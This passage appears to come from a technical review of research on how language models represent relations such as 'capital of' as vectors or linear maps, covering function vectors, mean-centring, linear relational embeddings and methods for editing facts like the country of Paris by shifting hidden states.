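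Excluding the query word makes the spouse questions solvable again, but for the reason Linzen gave. Even with r = 0, the search returns Pierre for Marie whenever Pierre's vector is the closest remaining one to Marie's.

### An offset inside a language model

*Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) found that GPT-2 Medium, a 24-layer model smaller than GPT-2 XL, uses something like this arithmetic for some relations. It could have worked differently, since a language model computes a new hidden state for a word in every context.

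They gave the model a question about the capital of France with its answer, followed by a question about the capital of Poland. After each layer, they converted the hidden state at the last position into token scores. At layer 18, the top token was "Poland". At layer 19, adding the MLP's output vector changed the top token to "Warsaw", so this single vector acted as an offset from a country to its capital.

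To test whether the vector worked for other countries, they ran the model on strings of unrelated words, such as "table mug free China table mug free China table mug free". The natural continuation is "China", and nothing in the string has to do with capitals. When they replaced the outputs of MLPs from about layer 18 to the last layer with the saved vector, the model's top answer became "Beijing".

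Across all the countries, the right capital became the top answer 21.3% of the time, and its typical rank improved from about tenth to third. Merullo and colleagues obtained vectors for two other tasks in the same way. The vector for capitalising a word succeeded 53.5% of the time, and the vector for the past tense succeeded 7.8% of the time.

That is a strong result for a vector saved from a single prompt, but the method is far from reliable for retrieving facts. For 37% of the countries, the vector had no real effect, perhaps because the model only weakly associated the less familiar countries with their capitals. The vector also produced some wrong cities, such as Vienna for Armenia. Replacing the output of one layer moved the right answer up the ranking but not to the top. In GPT-J, the same procedure worked well for capitalising words but only weakly for capital cities and past tenses.

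The mechanism also seems to be limited to cases where the answer has to come from training rather than from the prompt. When the prompt included the sentence "The capital of Poland is Warsaw", "Warsaw" became the top token at layer 16, without the earlier run of layers in which "Poland" was the top token. Merullo and colleagues' explanation is that attention can copy an answer that is already in the prompt, while the later MLPs convert a subject into an answer that isn't there.

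They tested this explanation by removing MLPs, starting from the last layer. One task asked for the colour of an object described in the prompt. In one version the model could copy the colour ("brown"), and in the other it had to capitalise it ("Brown"). In BLOOM, a model with 176 billion weights, removing 24 MLPs lowered accuracy by 17% when the model could copy the answer and by 73%, to 1%, when it had to capitalise it. So if a prompt states that Paris is in Germany, the model may reach "Germany" without the step that these vectors imitate.

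Merullo and colleagues also tested six more relations and found no sign of the mechanism in the three that weren't one-to-one, such as a person's nationality or a country's official language. In those three, the subject never became the top-scoring token before the answer did. This evidence comes from reading token scores at each layer, not from moving vectors between prompts, and one of the one-to-one relations, noun plurals, mostly lacked the pattern too. Still, "is in the country of" is many-to-one, like the relations where they found no sign of the mechanism.

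### Vector arithmetic in a subspace

Hidden states contain much besides a word's meaning, including its spelling, which may be why plain offsets do poorly. Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025) tested this on Llama 2 7B in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*.

Each attention layer in such a model has several heads that work in parallel, and each head adds its own vector to the residual stream. A head reads hidden states and multiplies them by a fixed matrix, which determines what information it passes on. Earlier work by Feucht and others had identified some heads that copy a word's meaning and others that copy its exact tokens. Feucht and colleagues added up the matrices of the top 80 meaning-copying heads and multiplied each word's hidden state by the result. They then tried the usual analogies, such as Athens − Greece + China, on the transformed vectors.

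The closest vector was the right one 47% of the time with the raw hidden states and 80% of the time with the transformed ones. For capital cities, the arithmetic was as accurate as the model was when given five worked examples in the prompt. The heads that copy exact tokens gave a different transformation, which did better on questions about the form of a word, such as coding − code + dance. Keeping only 256 of the 4,096 dimensions did not reduce accuracy for either transformation.

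Transforming the vectors does not remove the algebraic limits on adding a single difference vector. Feucht and colleagues did not expect the method to work for opposites, because the same vector would have to lead from each word to the other, and they suggest that the same limits explain its failure on some many-to-one tasks. Their test was easier than that of Mikolov and colleagues in one respect, because it searched only the words in each task rather than a whole vocabulary. When the method failed on simple tasks such as forming "dancing" from "dance", it often returned one of the words in the question, as word2vec did.

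These results suggest that relation offsets exist for some one-to-one relations but are mixed with other information in the raw hidden state. Feucht and colleagues compared vectors without adding any back into the running model, so the results don't show that adding a cleaned-up offset would change the model's output.

### Function vectors

A single vector could also represent a relation by causing later layers to retrieve the object, rather than by being the difference between subject and object. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li and colleagues, 2023) extracted vectors of this kind from prompts that demonstrate a task by example, such as a list of countries and their capitals with the last capital missing.

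They first ran the model on many such prompts for one task and averaged each attention head's output at the last position. Next, they shuffled the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer showed what the task was. They then replaced one head's output with its saved average and measured

effect of the head = probability of the right answer with the replacement − probability without it

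In GPT-J, they averaged this effect over all the tasks and kept the ten heads with the largest values, out of 448. The function vector for a task is the sum of those ten heads' average outputs on that task:

v = ā₁ + ā₂ + … + ā₁₀

Todd and colleagues added this vector at the last position of a prompt that contained no examples. They used six tasks (opposites, capitalisation, capital cities, French translation, past tense and plurals) and counted only questions that the model answered correctly when given ten examples. GPT-J's average accuracy rose from 5.5% to 57.5%, and Llama 2 70B's rose from 8.2% to 83.8%. On capital cities alone, GPT-J reached 83.2%.

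The vectors also worked in ordinary sentences. GPT-J normally continues "When you think of Netherlands," with tulips, windmills and cheese. Adding the function vector for capitals made it continue with Amsterdam. For this sentence pattern, the share of continuations that mentioned the right capital rose from 7.4% to 72.4%.

A function vector isn't a relation offset, even though researchers add both in the same way. One and the same vector turns a word into its opposite in either direction, which no fixed offset can do. Another leads from Sunday to Monday and from December to January. There is no contradiction with the algebra, because the later layers process the sum before it becomes an answer. If f stands for those layers, the requirement is

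f(Marie + v) = Pierre and f(Pierre + v) = Marie

and a nonlinear f can satisfy both with a v that isn't zero.

The layers at which the vector works support this reading. Function vectors are most effective in the early and middle layers and have almost no effect near the end, where few layers remain to carry out the task. Merullo and colleagues' vectors work best in late layers, as expected if they are closer to an answer. Todd and colleagues also built substitute vectors that favoured the same 100 top tokens as the originals. For opposites, the substitute scored 4.8% and the original 48.2%, so most of the effect doesn't come from raising the scores of likely answers. *Steerable but Not Decodable* similarly found that, across 12 tasks and six models, function vectors often produced the right answer even though no intermediate layer showed it when converted into token scores.

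Vectors for tasks can sometimes be added and subtracted. Todd and colleagues took the vector for "give the capital of the first country in the list", subtracted the one for "copy the first item" and added the one for "copy the last item". With the combined vector, GPT-J gave the capital of the last country 60% of the time, compared with 32% when the prompt contained ten examples of that task. But Llama 2 13B was right 37% of the time with the combined vector and 86% with the examples, and most of the other combinations they tried in GPT-J did worse than examples.

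### Subtracting the average activation

Todd and colleagues had started with something simpler than a search over heads, which was to average the whole hidden state over a task's prompts. In GPT-J this average raised accuracy without examples only from 5.5% to 9.5%. Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, traced part of the problem to a large component that nearly all hidden states share. They write the state for example i as

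xᵢ = αᵢf + b + noise

where f is the direction for the task, αᵢ is the amount of it present and b is the shared component. Averaging over many examples removes the noise but leaves b. Their remedy, mean-centring, is to subtract the average state on general text, which is approximately b. What remains is a difference vector: the mean for the task minus the mean for everything.

The shared component can hide the task completely. Jorgensen and colleagues averaged GPT-2 XL's hidden states over fantasy, science fiction and sports stories. For all three genres, the tokens that best matched the average were "unthinkable", "enormous" and "massive". After centring, the fantasy vector matched "enchanted", "mystical" and "magical".

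On the six tasks of Todd and colleagues, centring the average hidden state at layer 15 of GPT-J raised accuracy from 29.2% to 45.7%, mostly because of gains on capitals and French translation. Centring didn't help at every layer, and 45.7% is still below the 57.5% that Todd and colleagues got from selected heads. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) applies centring to individual heads, building function vectors from how they deviate from their average.

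### One relation in several question formats

Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, found that the function vector for a relation such as "opposite of" depends heavily on whether the examples are open or multiple-choice questions, so it doesn't represent only the relation. They extracted function vectors for seven relations from open questions in English, open questions in another language, and multiple-choice questions in English, using Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models with up to 72 billion weights. Vectors for the same relation were nearly orthogonal when one came from open questions and the other from multiple-choice questions. In Llama 3.1 70B, vectors from the same type of question had an average cosine of 0.90.

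Opiełka and colleagues then looked for heads whose outputs were similar for the same relation, whatever the format, and summed those heads' outputs to get what they call concept vectors. In every model, the 20 best heads of this kind included at most four of the 20 best heads of the earlier kind.

They compared the two kinds of vector on prompts that mixed examples of English opposites with examples of translation into French. In one prompt that ended with "salty", Llama 3.1 70B leaned towards translating the word and gave its opposite, "sweet", a probability of 2%. They added vectors for "opposite of" from each format and recorded which token gained the most:

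| Source of the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open questions in English | "sweet", +56 points | "sweet", +49 points |
| Open questions in French | "su", as in "sucré", +31 points | "sweet", +54 points |
| Multiple choice in English | an opening bracket, +53 points | "sweet", +35 points |

The function vector from multiple-choice questions had mainly captured how such answers begin. Concept vectors were more consistent, but as with probes, the most consistent representation isn't the one that determines the answer. Concept vectors had very little effect on prompts without examples, and they could strengthen a relation already in the prompt but not introduce one.

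Function vectors still help after smaller changes of format. Todd and colleagues tested them in GPT-J with 20 other question-and-answer templates, and the vectors raised average accuracy without examples from 6.2% to 40.0%. Replacing examples with written instructions is a bigger change. Opiełka and colleagues summarise *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) as finding that different ways of prompting for a task produce different representations of it.

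An editing vector collected from "Paris is in the country of" might also work on "Paris lies in" but fail on a multiple-choice question about the same fact. Testing on the paraphrases in CounterFact wouldn't reveal this failure, since they are all sentences for the model to complete.

### Relation vectors in factual recall

Function vectors come from lists of examples, whereas edits usually concern plain factual prompts. Wang, Whyte and Xu (2024), in *Locating and Extracting Relational Concepts in Large Language Models*, looked for relation vectors in such prompts. They found hidden states at the last position that affect the answer only through the relation. This agrees with Geva and colleagues' finding that the relation reaches the last position before the subject does.

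Wang and colleagues moved these states into other prompts, which made the model recall the same relation for a new subject. They also used the states to rewrite the relation in a prompt. In a prompt about Paris, for example, one could replace "is in the country of" with "has the mayor". This changes the question the model answers, but the model still places Paris in France.

In *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, Popovič and Färber (2026) trained linear probes to identify which relation a model was recalling. The vectors that individual attention heads add to the residual stream were comparatively good inputs for these probes. Some relations were easier to identify than others, depending in part on how specific the relation was and how many heads shared the signal. Because these results come from probes, they don't show that adding the vectors back would steer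 the model.

### Relations stated only in the prompt

A text can also state relations that the model has never seen, such as "Jose was born in Austin and is now living in Berlin." In *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026) studied how Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B keep track of such relations. They numbered the people and the relations in each text by order of appearance. Jose might be person 2, with "born in" as relation 1 and "living in" as relation 2. A linear method could recover the person and relation numbers almost perfectly from the middle-layer hidden state of a word such as "Berlin". When plotted in two dimensions, these hidden states formed a grid with one cell for each combination of person and relation.

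The models use this grid to answer. When Dai and colleagues moved the state for "Berlin" away from its cell, the score for "Berlin" as the answer fell, while moving states in random directions had little effect. They also added the average step from one relation to the next to a token in the question. The score of the original answer fell, and the score of the answer in the neighbouring cell rose.

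There is a difference vector here as well, but it mostly encodes a position in the text. The vector that leads from where Jose lives to the next fact about him would, in a different text, lead from a person's job to that person's hobby. Meaning has some influence, since relations with similar meanings lie closer together in the grid. The grid also shifts with the subject matter, so a grid fitted to one kind of text could be read well in another only after Dai and colleagues added a vector for the average difference between the two. Their texts were synthetic, and they do not claim that the grid is the only mechanism.

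## How can a linear map of a relation yield an edit?

A matrix can map both Paris and Lyon exactly to France by discarding whatever distinguishes the two cities, which adding a fixed offset cannot do. In *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023) found that for many relations, a language model behaves almost as if it multiplied the subject's hidden state by one matrix and added one vector. Running this map backwards gives a vector to add to the subject's hidden state to change the answer.

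### Approximating the model with an affine map

In the prompt "Paris is in the country of", let s be the hidden state at the last token of "Paris" after some layer. Let o be the final hidden state at the end of the prompt, from which the model computes its answer. The later layers, including the attention that carries information from "Paris" to the end of the prompt, together form a function F with o = F(s). F is far from linear in general. Hernandez and colleagues' hypothesis was that, within one relation, an affine map comes close to it:

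F(s) ≈ Ws + b

They computed W and b from the model itself instead of training them. Near any one subject s₀, a smooth function is close to its first-order Taylor approximation,

F(s) ≈ F(s₀) + J(s − s₀)

where J is again the Jacobian. Here it records how much each entry of o moves when each entry of s moves. Multiplying out gives W = J and b = F(s₀) − Js₀. An approximation made at Paris might not suit Kyoto, so they averaged over eight example subjects:

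W = mean of Jᵢ

b = mean of [F(sᵢ) − Jᵢsᵢ]

Each of the eight prompts began with the other seven examples and their answers, which made the model more likely to answer the intended question. In GPT-J, s and o each have 4,096 entries, so W has almost 17 million.

Hernandez and colleagues call this map a linear relational embedding. The name comes from work by Paccanaro and Hinton, published around 2000, that represented concepts as vectors and relations as matrices.

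### Layer normalisation and the scaling factor

Before attention or an MLP processes a hidden state, layer normalisation rescales the state to a standard length. In simplified form, it turns both (3, 4) and (6, 8) into (0.6, 0.8). The model's later computation therefore depends little on the length of the state, whereas Ws doubles when s doubles, so the Jacobian can give the right direction for a change in o but the wrong size.

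For example, suppose that F only rescales a state with two entries to length 1, and that the example subjects are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Going from one to the other changes the output by (−1, 1). At (1, 0), a small change to the first entry alters only the length, so the Jacobian there ignores it. At (0, 1), the Jacobian ignores the second entry for the same reason. Averaging the two Jacobians gives a matrix that halves every vector, so

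W(−1, 1) = (−½, ½)

The direction is right, but the change is half as large as it should be. Multiplying W by 2 corrects it.

Hernandez and colleagues compared how far o really moves between two subjects in GPT-J with how far W predicts it will move. The real change was about 2.5 times as large for athletes and their sports, and 4.2 times as large for countries and their capitals. They therefore added a scaling factor β,

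F(s) ≈ βWs + b

and used one value of β for each model, 2.25 for GPT-J. This raised the average faithfulness across relations from 43% to 59%.

Normalisation may not be the only reason the Jacobians are too small. In Gupta and colleagues' early-layer tests on days of the week, the output changed little near each day. If the same is true of countries, Jacobians measured only at the example subjects will be too small.

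Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, give another way to understand β. They apply it to the Jacobians inside b as well, so that the map becomes

F(s) ≈ mean of F(sᵢ) + β × mean of Jᵢ(s − sᵢ)

The first term is the same for every subject and dominates when β is 1, so the map gives much the same answer for every city. A larger β gives more weight to how Paris differs from the examples.

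### Running the map backwards

To move Paris to Germany, take a city that the model already places there, such as Berlin. Call its hidden state s′ and the final state of its prompt o′. If the same map describes both cities, then

o = βWs + b

o′ = βWs′ + b

Subtracting one equation from the other removes b:

o′ − o = βW(s′ − s)

The step from s to s′ is therefore

Δs = (1/β) W⁻¹(o′ − o)

Hernandez and colleagues found that edits needed a larger step than this, so they dropped the factor 1/β and used

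Δs = W⁻¹(o′ − o)

The edit adds Δs to the hidden state at the last token of "Paris", and the model continues from there. The vector o′ − o is a prompt difference taken at the end of the model, and W⁻¹ converts it into a change to the subject's hidden state many layers earlier.

This procedure needs a subject that already has the new object. Many subjects have Germany as their object, but there may be none for a chief executive appointed after the training data ended.

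### Why a full inverse fails

A matrix stretches some directions much more than others. Its singular values are the amounts of stretching, and its inverse divides by them. Suppose that

W = | 2  0 |
  | 0  0.01 |

and that o′ − o is (2, 0.1), where the 0.1 is only an error of approximation. The full inverse gives

Δs = (2/2, 0.1/0.01) = (1, 10)

The 1 is the useful part of the edit. The 10 comes from dividing a small error by a tiny singular value, and it makes up nearly all of the vector. The real model is not linear over such a distance, so the edit could move the hidden state to where the linear approximation no longer holds. If the approximation did hold there, the 10 would do little harm, because W would shrink it back to 0.1.

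A low-rank pseudo-inverse, written W†, inverts only the largest singular values. In the example, it gives (1, 0). Hernandez and colleagues chose the rank, which is the number of singular values kept, separately for each relation. In GPT-J it ranged from 17 to 243, out of a possible 4,096. Edits succeeded more often as the rank increased to about 256 and less often after that. Faithfulness stayed level, because directions that W barely stretches contribute little when the map is applied forwards.

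The pseudo-inverse should also limit what the edit takes from Berlin. If the map were exact and W had a full inverse, s + Δs would be Berlin's entire hidden state, and the model would presumably put Paris on the Spree as well. With the pseudo-inverse, and with β equal to 1, the edit is instead

Δs = W†W(s′ − s)

Multiplying the difference between Berlin and Paris by W†W keeps only the part that lies along the directions the relation's map stretches most. Ideally, that part concerns only the country. Hernandez and colleagues checked whether the new object became the answer, but they did not measure whether the edit preserved the model's other knowledge about the subject.

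### Tests on 47 relations

They assembled more than 10,000 facts covering 47 relations, of which 26 were factual and the others covered common sense, word forms and social biases such as the presumed gender of an occupation. They tested GPT-J in most detail, and also GPT-2 XL and LLaMA 13B. For each model they used only the facts that it already recalled correctly, which for GPT-J meant 4,652 of the 9,696 factual ones. They repeated each test 24 times with different examples, using the layer and rank that gave the best causality score. They counted an edit as successful only if the first token of the new object became the model's top prediction.

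These are some of the results for GPT-J:

| Relation | Faithfulness | Causality score |
|---|---|---|
| Country's largest city | 92% | 99% |
| Country's capital | 88% | 99% |
| Country's currency | 58% | 98% |
| City's country | 44% | 89% |
| Landmark's country | 36% | 68% |
| Company's headquarters | 21% | 49% |
| Company's chief executive | 6% | 31% |
| Star's constellation | 41% | 27% |

Faithfulness was above 60% for almost half of the 47 relations. For companies' chief executives, no linear method Hernandez and colleagues tried exceeded 6%, even though GPT-J named the right person for 69 companies. The map also did poorly for people's mothers and fathers. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that relations whose answers are names of people or companies have too many possible answers for the model to encode linearly at one layer.

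In the examples examined, the edited model continued prompts fluently. After an edit changed Siri's creator from Apple to Google, GPT-J continued "Siri was created by" with "Google and it has become a huge success within Google Maps."

They also compared the edit with replacing the subject's entire hidden state, which in the running example means putting Berlin's state in place of Paris's. This replacement should be an upper bound on the edit's success. For the relations they plotted, the edit did about as well as the replacement, and the success of both rose and fell together across layers. Inserting o′ itself, or the output vector for the new word, did not produce this pattern, so the edit was not simply writing the answer at the subject's position.

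In GPT-J, faithfulness and the causality score had a correlation of 0.84 across relations. This figure is somewhat inflated, because Hernandez and colleagues chose β to maximize the agreement between the two measures. The correlation was 0.58 at a β of 1, and 0.74 when they chose the layer and rank for faithfulness instead of for successful edits. Still, the correlation was similar in other models, at 0.85 in GPT-2 XL and 0.83 in LLaMA 13B.

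Counting only first tokens can also inflate the scores. The relation between people and their universities has a causality score of 91%, but its 69 universities have only 37 different first tokens, because many names begin with "University". Rohweder and colleagues found a more extreme case in OLMo-3-7B, a model from 2025. Their maps for presidents' birth and election years at first scored 100%, because both the map and the model were predicting the space before the year. After a correction, the scores fell to 74% and 79%.

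### The fixed offset as a baseline

Hernandez and colleagues also tested the relation offset, using the same number of examples:

F(s) ≈ s + mean of (oᵢ − sᵢ)

Adding a constant vector to s was less faithful than the affine map in every category of relation. This test is harder than a word2vec analogy because s and o come from different layers and positions, whereas word2vec's offsets connect vectors of the same kind. But it is the relevant test for imitating the model's recall by adding a constant.

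A linear regression fitted to eight examples also did worse than the Jacobian map. The Jacobian map itself did worse when applied to the subject's vector before the first layer. That drop fits Geva and colleagues' finding that early layers add facts about the subject, since a map applied before those layers has less to extract.

### Why the edit has to come early

The map for athletes' sports worked well from about layer 7 to layer 17 of GPT-J's 28 layers, and then its faithfulness collapsed. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that the hidden state at a name such as "Lionel Messi" has to both describe Messi and predict the next word, "plays", and that in late layers the prediction may overwrite the description. To test this, they removed the words for the relation, so that the examples read "LeBron James basketball" and the sport was the next word. With this change, faithfulness kept rising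 in the late layers.

Edits stop working at even earlier layers than the map does. When an edit changes the state at "Paris" in a late layer, attention in earlier layers has already copied information about the original Paris to later positions, and the edit does not change those copies. Replacing the whole state fails at similar layers, so the map is probably not the cause. In GPT-J, the best layer was 11 or lower for every relation, and for the country of a city it was layer 2. By contrast, Cao and colleagues' edits at the last token of the prompt worked only in the upper half of GPT-2 XL. Both results fit the order of recall that Geva and colleagues found.

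### Edits that succeed where the map fails

Causality scores were higher than faithfulness scores for almost every relation. For cities and their countries, the map reproduced GPT-J's answer 44% of the time, but edits computed from it succeeded 89% of the time.

A linear map can yield an edit partly because editing requires less of the map than faithfulness does. To be faithful, the map has to replace all the later layers and score the right word above every other word in the vocabulary. In an edit, the map only supplies a change to s, and the model's own layers compute the output from there.

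Errors in b don't matter either. If b makes the map score "United States" too high for every city, the map will often give the wrong country, but the edit is unaffected because b has cancelled and the model itself produced o and o′. The size of the step also matters less. A vector that is too long still produces Germany if it points roughly the right way and doesn't disrupt the rest of the computation.

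A relation may therefore be editable even if its faithfulness is low, though high faithfulness doesn't guarantee that editing will work. Constellations are an exception in the table because they have more faithful predictions than successful edits.

### Reading a fact that the prompt contradicts

The forward map can also recover the true answer from a hidden state when the prompt states something false. Hernandez and colleagues wrote 11,891 prompts that stated a falsehood twice, such as that the capital of England is Oslo, and then began the sentence a third time. GPT-J gave the true answer only 2% of the time. When they applied the relation's map to the hidden state at the last mention of the subject, the true answer ranked first 54% of the time and in the top three 71% of the time.

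The prompt changed the model's answer, but in many cases the original fact could still be read from the subject's state. An edit to that state targets the stored information instead.

### What the matrix and the fixed vector contribute

Because b cancels, an edit depends only on W, and how well W works without b varies by relation. *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (Xia and Kalita, 2025) tested this by leaving b out, using an adapted set of word analogies with 40 relations and 50 pairs in each. For 14 relations between forms of a word, such as singular and plural, Ws alone matched GPT-J's answer 90% of the time, compared with 95% for the full map. For the remaining relations, which included encyclopedic facts, Ws alone matched 40% of the time, compared with 61% for the full map.

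Xia and Kalita found that adding a vector without multiplying by a matrix could not reproduce the relations between word forms. It did better on the typical colours of things, which they tested in several languages with Llama 7B. On colours, multiplying the subject's state s by the matrix W scored 19%, adding the vector b to s scored 45%, and the full map scored 70%. They did not test edits.

Rohweder and colleagues swapped parts between two linear maps, one for a country's capital and one for its largest city. They tested 22 countries, such as Turkey, where the two cities differ and OLMo-3-7B knew both. The capital map gave the right answer for 12 of them. Combining its fixed vector with the matrix from the largest-city map, the part that depends on the subject, still gave 12 correct capitals. The opposite swap lowered the number of correct largest cities from 12 to 8. The fixed vectors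 alone gave no correct answers. In these two maps, then, the fixed vector mostly determines whether the output is the capital or the largest city, and the matrix supplies information about the country that is useful for both.

That could be a problem for editing, since the edit uses only the matrix. If the matrices for "capital" and "largest city" are nearly interchangeable, a vector meant to replace Ankara as Turkey's capital may also change the model's answer about the country's largest city. Rohweder and colleagues did not test this.

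Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025), in *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, applied each relation's map to the subjects of every other relation and found similar overlap across many relations. The maps for the gender associated with an occupation, a university degree and a personal characteristic could replace one another, with faithfulness of about 65% in every combination. The maps for several relations involving countries could also replace one another. They conclude that a map extracts a broad property, such as gender or country, rather than one specific relation. Some of the overlap was unrelated to meaning. The map for a word's first letter worked for superlatives, probably because "fast" and "fastest" begin with the same token.

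Because of this overlap and other structure the maps share, Christ and colleagues could compress all 47 of them from about 788 million numbers to less than one million. The compressed maps reproduced the facts they were trained on better than separate Jacobian maps did, but they were much weaker on new subjects. On a larger set of 79 relations, the compressed maps gave the right answer for 42% of new subjects on average, compared with 30% for always guessing the relation's most common answer.

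If one property underlies several relations, using the country relation's linear map to edit the country of Paris might also change the language or currency that the model associates with the city. That wider change would be useful to someone who wants the model to treat Paris as a German city, but not to someone correcting a single database entry.

### Why some relations are more linear than others

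The frequency of facts in the training data is one likely reason that causality scores differ between relations. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) counted how often the subject and object of each fact appeared together in the texts used to train OLMo-1B, OLMo-7B and GPT-J. Across 25 factual relations in the OLMo models, the average joint count correlated with the causality score at 0.82, compared with 0.66 for subject counts alone and 0.59 for object counts alone.

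Relations generally had causality scores above 90% once their subject-object pairs had appeared together in the training data about 1,000 times on average for OLMo-7B, 2,000 times for GPT-J and 4,000 times for OLMo-1B. Merullo and colleagues also had copies of the OLMo models saved during training, and the thresholds for those models held early in training as well as at the end. Their main causality score is looser than Hernandez and colleagues' because the new object doesn't have to become the top prediction.

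Frequency and linearity are correlated, but the study doesn't show that one causes the other. A model can also know a fact without encoding it linearly. With five examples in the prompt, OLMo-7B gave the right constellation for 84% of stars, but the causality score was only 44%. Stars and their constellations appeared together in its training data about 21 times on average. If the correlation holds for individual facts, this kind of edit will work best on well-known subjects, such as Paris, and worst on obscure ones.

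In OLMo-3-7B, Rohweder and colleagues found a weaker correlation, 0.46, between faithfulness and the number of joint appearances. They could predict faithfulness better without using the relation. They put each subject into the prompt "{subject} is known for" and subtracted the hidden states of other subjects of the same type, such as other countries, from its hidden state. They then multiplied each difference by the Jacobian for that other subject, averaged the results, and checked how highly the model's eventual answer ranked. Across 28 relations, this ranking correlated with faithfulness at 0.74. In six other models, the correlation ranged from 0.43 to 0.69.

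They suggest that a relation is linear when the subject's state already makes the answer prominent. The state for Russia readily evokes Moscow, but few people are known for who their father is. This could explain why the newer model does no better on some relations. In OLMo-3-7B, the map was 89% faithful for the countries of cities but only 5% faithful for chief executives. These scores may be slightly high, because Rohweder and colleagues chose the layer and β using the same subjects they used for scoring.

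A low score can also result from an inaccurate Jacobian estimate. In *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe to match a model's answers to questions about a sentence, such as its tense or whether it is true. In Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B, the probe predicted the answers about tense and truth well. The Jacobian method did nearly as well only for truth, and its results depended heavily on β. The two methods used different prompts, which may account for some of the gap. A trained probe can also find information that the model doesn't use, whereas the Jacobian comes from the model's own computation.

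*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) proves that, under certain conditions, if one model has a linear property of this kind, then every model that gives the same next-word probabilities has it too. Linearity therefore doesn't seem to be peculiar to one set of weights.

### Facts as sums of vectors

In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) offer a theory of why a linear edit could change one fact and leave the others alone. They consider a one-layer transformer that has to memorise R relations for each of N subjects, and they prove that it can do so if each subject's vector is a sum of its answers:

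s = v₁ + v₂ + … + v_R

Here v₁ might encode the country of Paris, v₂ its river and v₃ its mayor. The MLP then only has to select the part of the sum that answers the question, and doesn't need to store any facts. The vectors need about 6R log N entries, so doubling the number of subjects adds only a few entries for each relation.

If a model stored its facts this way, an edit would replace one term of the sum:

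s + v(country: Germany) − v(country: France)

Like a difference of concept directions, this vector would work equally well for Lyon, and it would leave the river and the mayor alone.

Ravfogel and colleagues trained small transformers on random facts about 4,096 subjects. With 128 entries per vector, the models memorised up to 16 relations perfectly, and a linear map could extract each answer from the subject's vector. The researchers used these maps to compute the smallest change to the hidden state that should replace one answer. When the vectors had enough entries, the model gave the new answer and mostly kept its answers for the other relations, which the 2023 experiments had not checked. As in GPT-J, the edits worked best with a truncated pseudo-inverse of the map.

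In another test, they froze the MLP and rewrote the subjects' vectors to encode a new set of random facts. The model answered many questions about the new facts correctly without retraining, so the MLP had learned to select answers, not just recall particular ones.

The theory also predicts that when the vectors have too few entries, the terms of the sum will overlap and the model will confuse one fact about a subject with another. In models with 16 relations and 24 to 48 entries per vector, 78 to 84% of the errors were of this kind, with the right subject but the wrong relation.

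These results may not carry over to large pretrained models, which have many layers and learn facts that are not random. Ravfogel and colleagues looked for the same structure in pretrained models by training linear probes on the subject's hidden state. On facts from Wikipedia, the probes correctly predicted the first token of the answer 53 to 55% of the time in three Llama and Qwen models, compared with 14 to 18% for always choosing the most common answer. They did not try the edits in those models, so it remains untested there whether changing one term leaves the others intact.

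## How is one answer's direction swapped for another's?

To make a model place Paris in Germany, Hernandez and colleagues needed the final state of a particular German city, so the edit vector depended on the city chosen. In *Identifying Linear Relational Concepts in Large Language Models*, Chanin, Hunter and Camburu (2024) used the same kind of inverted map to build one reusable direction for each answer, such as "located in France" or "located in Germany", which they call a linear relational concept. An edit subtracts the old answer's direction from the subject's hidden state and adds the new one's. This replacement would work if a subject's state were a sum of vectors for its answers, as in the theory of Ravfogel and colleagues.

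### Building a direction for "located in France"

Chanin and colleagues first fit the relation's affine map, Ws + b, by averaging Jacobians over 20 example subjects, spread as evenly as possible over the answers. They use only prompts that the model answers correctly, because they assume that a model doesn't encode a fact it gets wrong.

Their map ends at an earlier layer than that of Hernandez and colleagues. In Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers, it uses the hidden state of the subject's last token at layer 17 to predict the object's hidden state at layer 21 rather than the final layer. It also predicts the average over all of the object's tokens. A map that predicts only the first token can't distinguish "Bill Gates" from "Bill of Rights".

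Next, they invert the map, keeping only the 192 largest singular values. They apply the inverse to the object state o of every example whose answer is France, average the results, and divide the average by its length:

u = mean of W†(o − b)

v_France = u / ‖u‖

Since o is roughly Ws + b, each W†(o − b) is roughly W†Ws, the part of the city's hidden state that the map stretches most. The direction for France is therefore close to the average hidden state of French cities, with most of the information the relation doesn't use removed.

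The directions also work as a classifier that can identify a city's country. It takes the dot product of the city's hidden state with each country's direction and picks the country with the largest result. *Basic usage*, the documentation for Chanin's software library, gives an example in which "Beijing" matches "located in country: China" in the sentence "Beijing is a northern city", which doesn't mention China.

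### Making the swap

The edit changes the hidden state h at the subject's last token:

h becomes h + β‖h‖(v_new − v_old)

Here ‖h‖ is the length of the hidden state and β is a steering coefficient. This β is unrelated to the one Hernandez and colleagues used to correct their Jacobians. Chanin and colleagues leave out that earlier β because normalising the directions would cancel it.

Suppose that the state for "Paris" has length 100, β is 0.075, and the directions for Germany and France have a cosine of 0.2. Both directions have length 1, so the length of their difference is

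√(1 + 1 − 2 × 0.2) = √1.6 ≈ 1.26

and the length of the shift is

0.075 × 100 × 1.26 ≈ 9.5

The edit moves the state by almost a tenth of the state's length. Chanin and colleagues tried values of β between 0 and 1 in steps of 0.005, and settled on 0.075 for Llama 2 7B and 0.05 for GPT-J.

### Why they edit every layer

Chanin and colleagues make this change at every layer. Later tokens have already copied information from the original subject by the late layers, so if only one layer were edited, directions learned late in the model would score poorly, however good they were.

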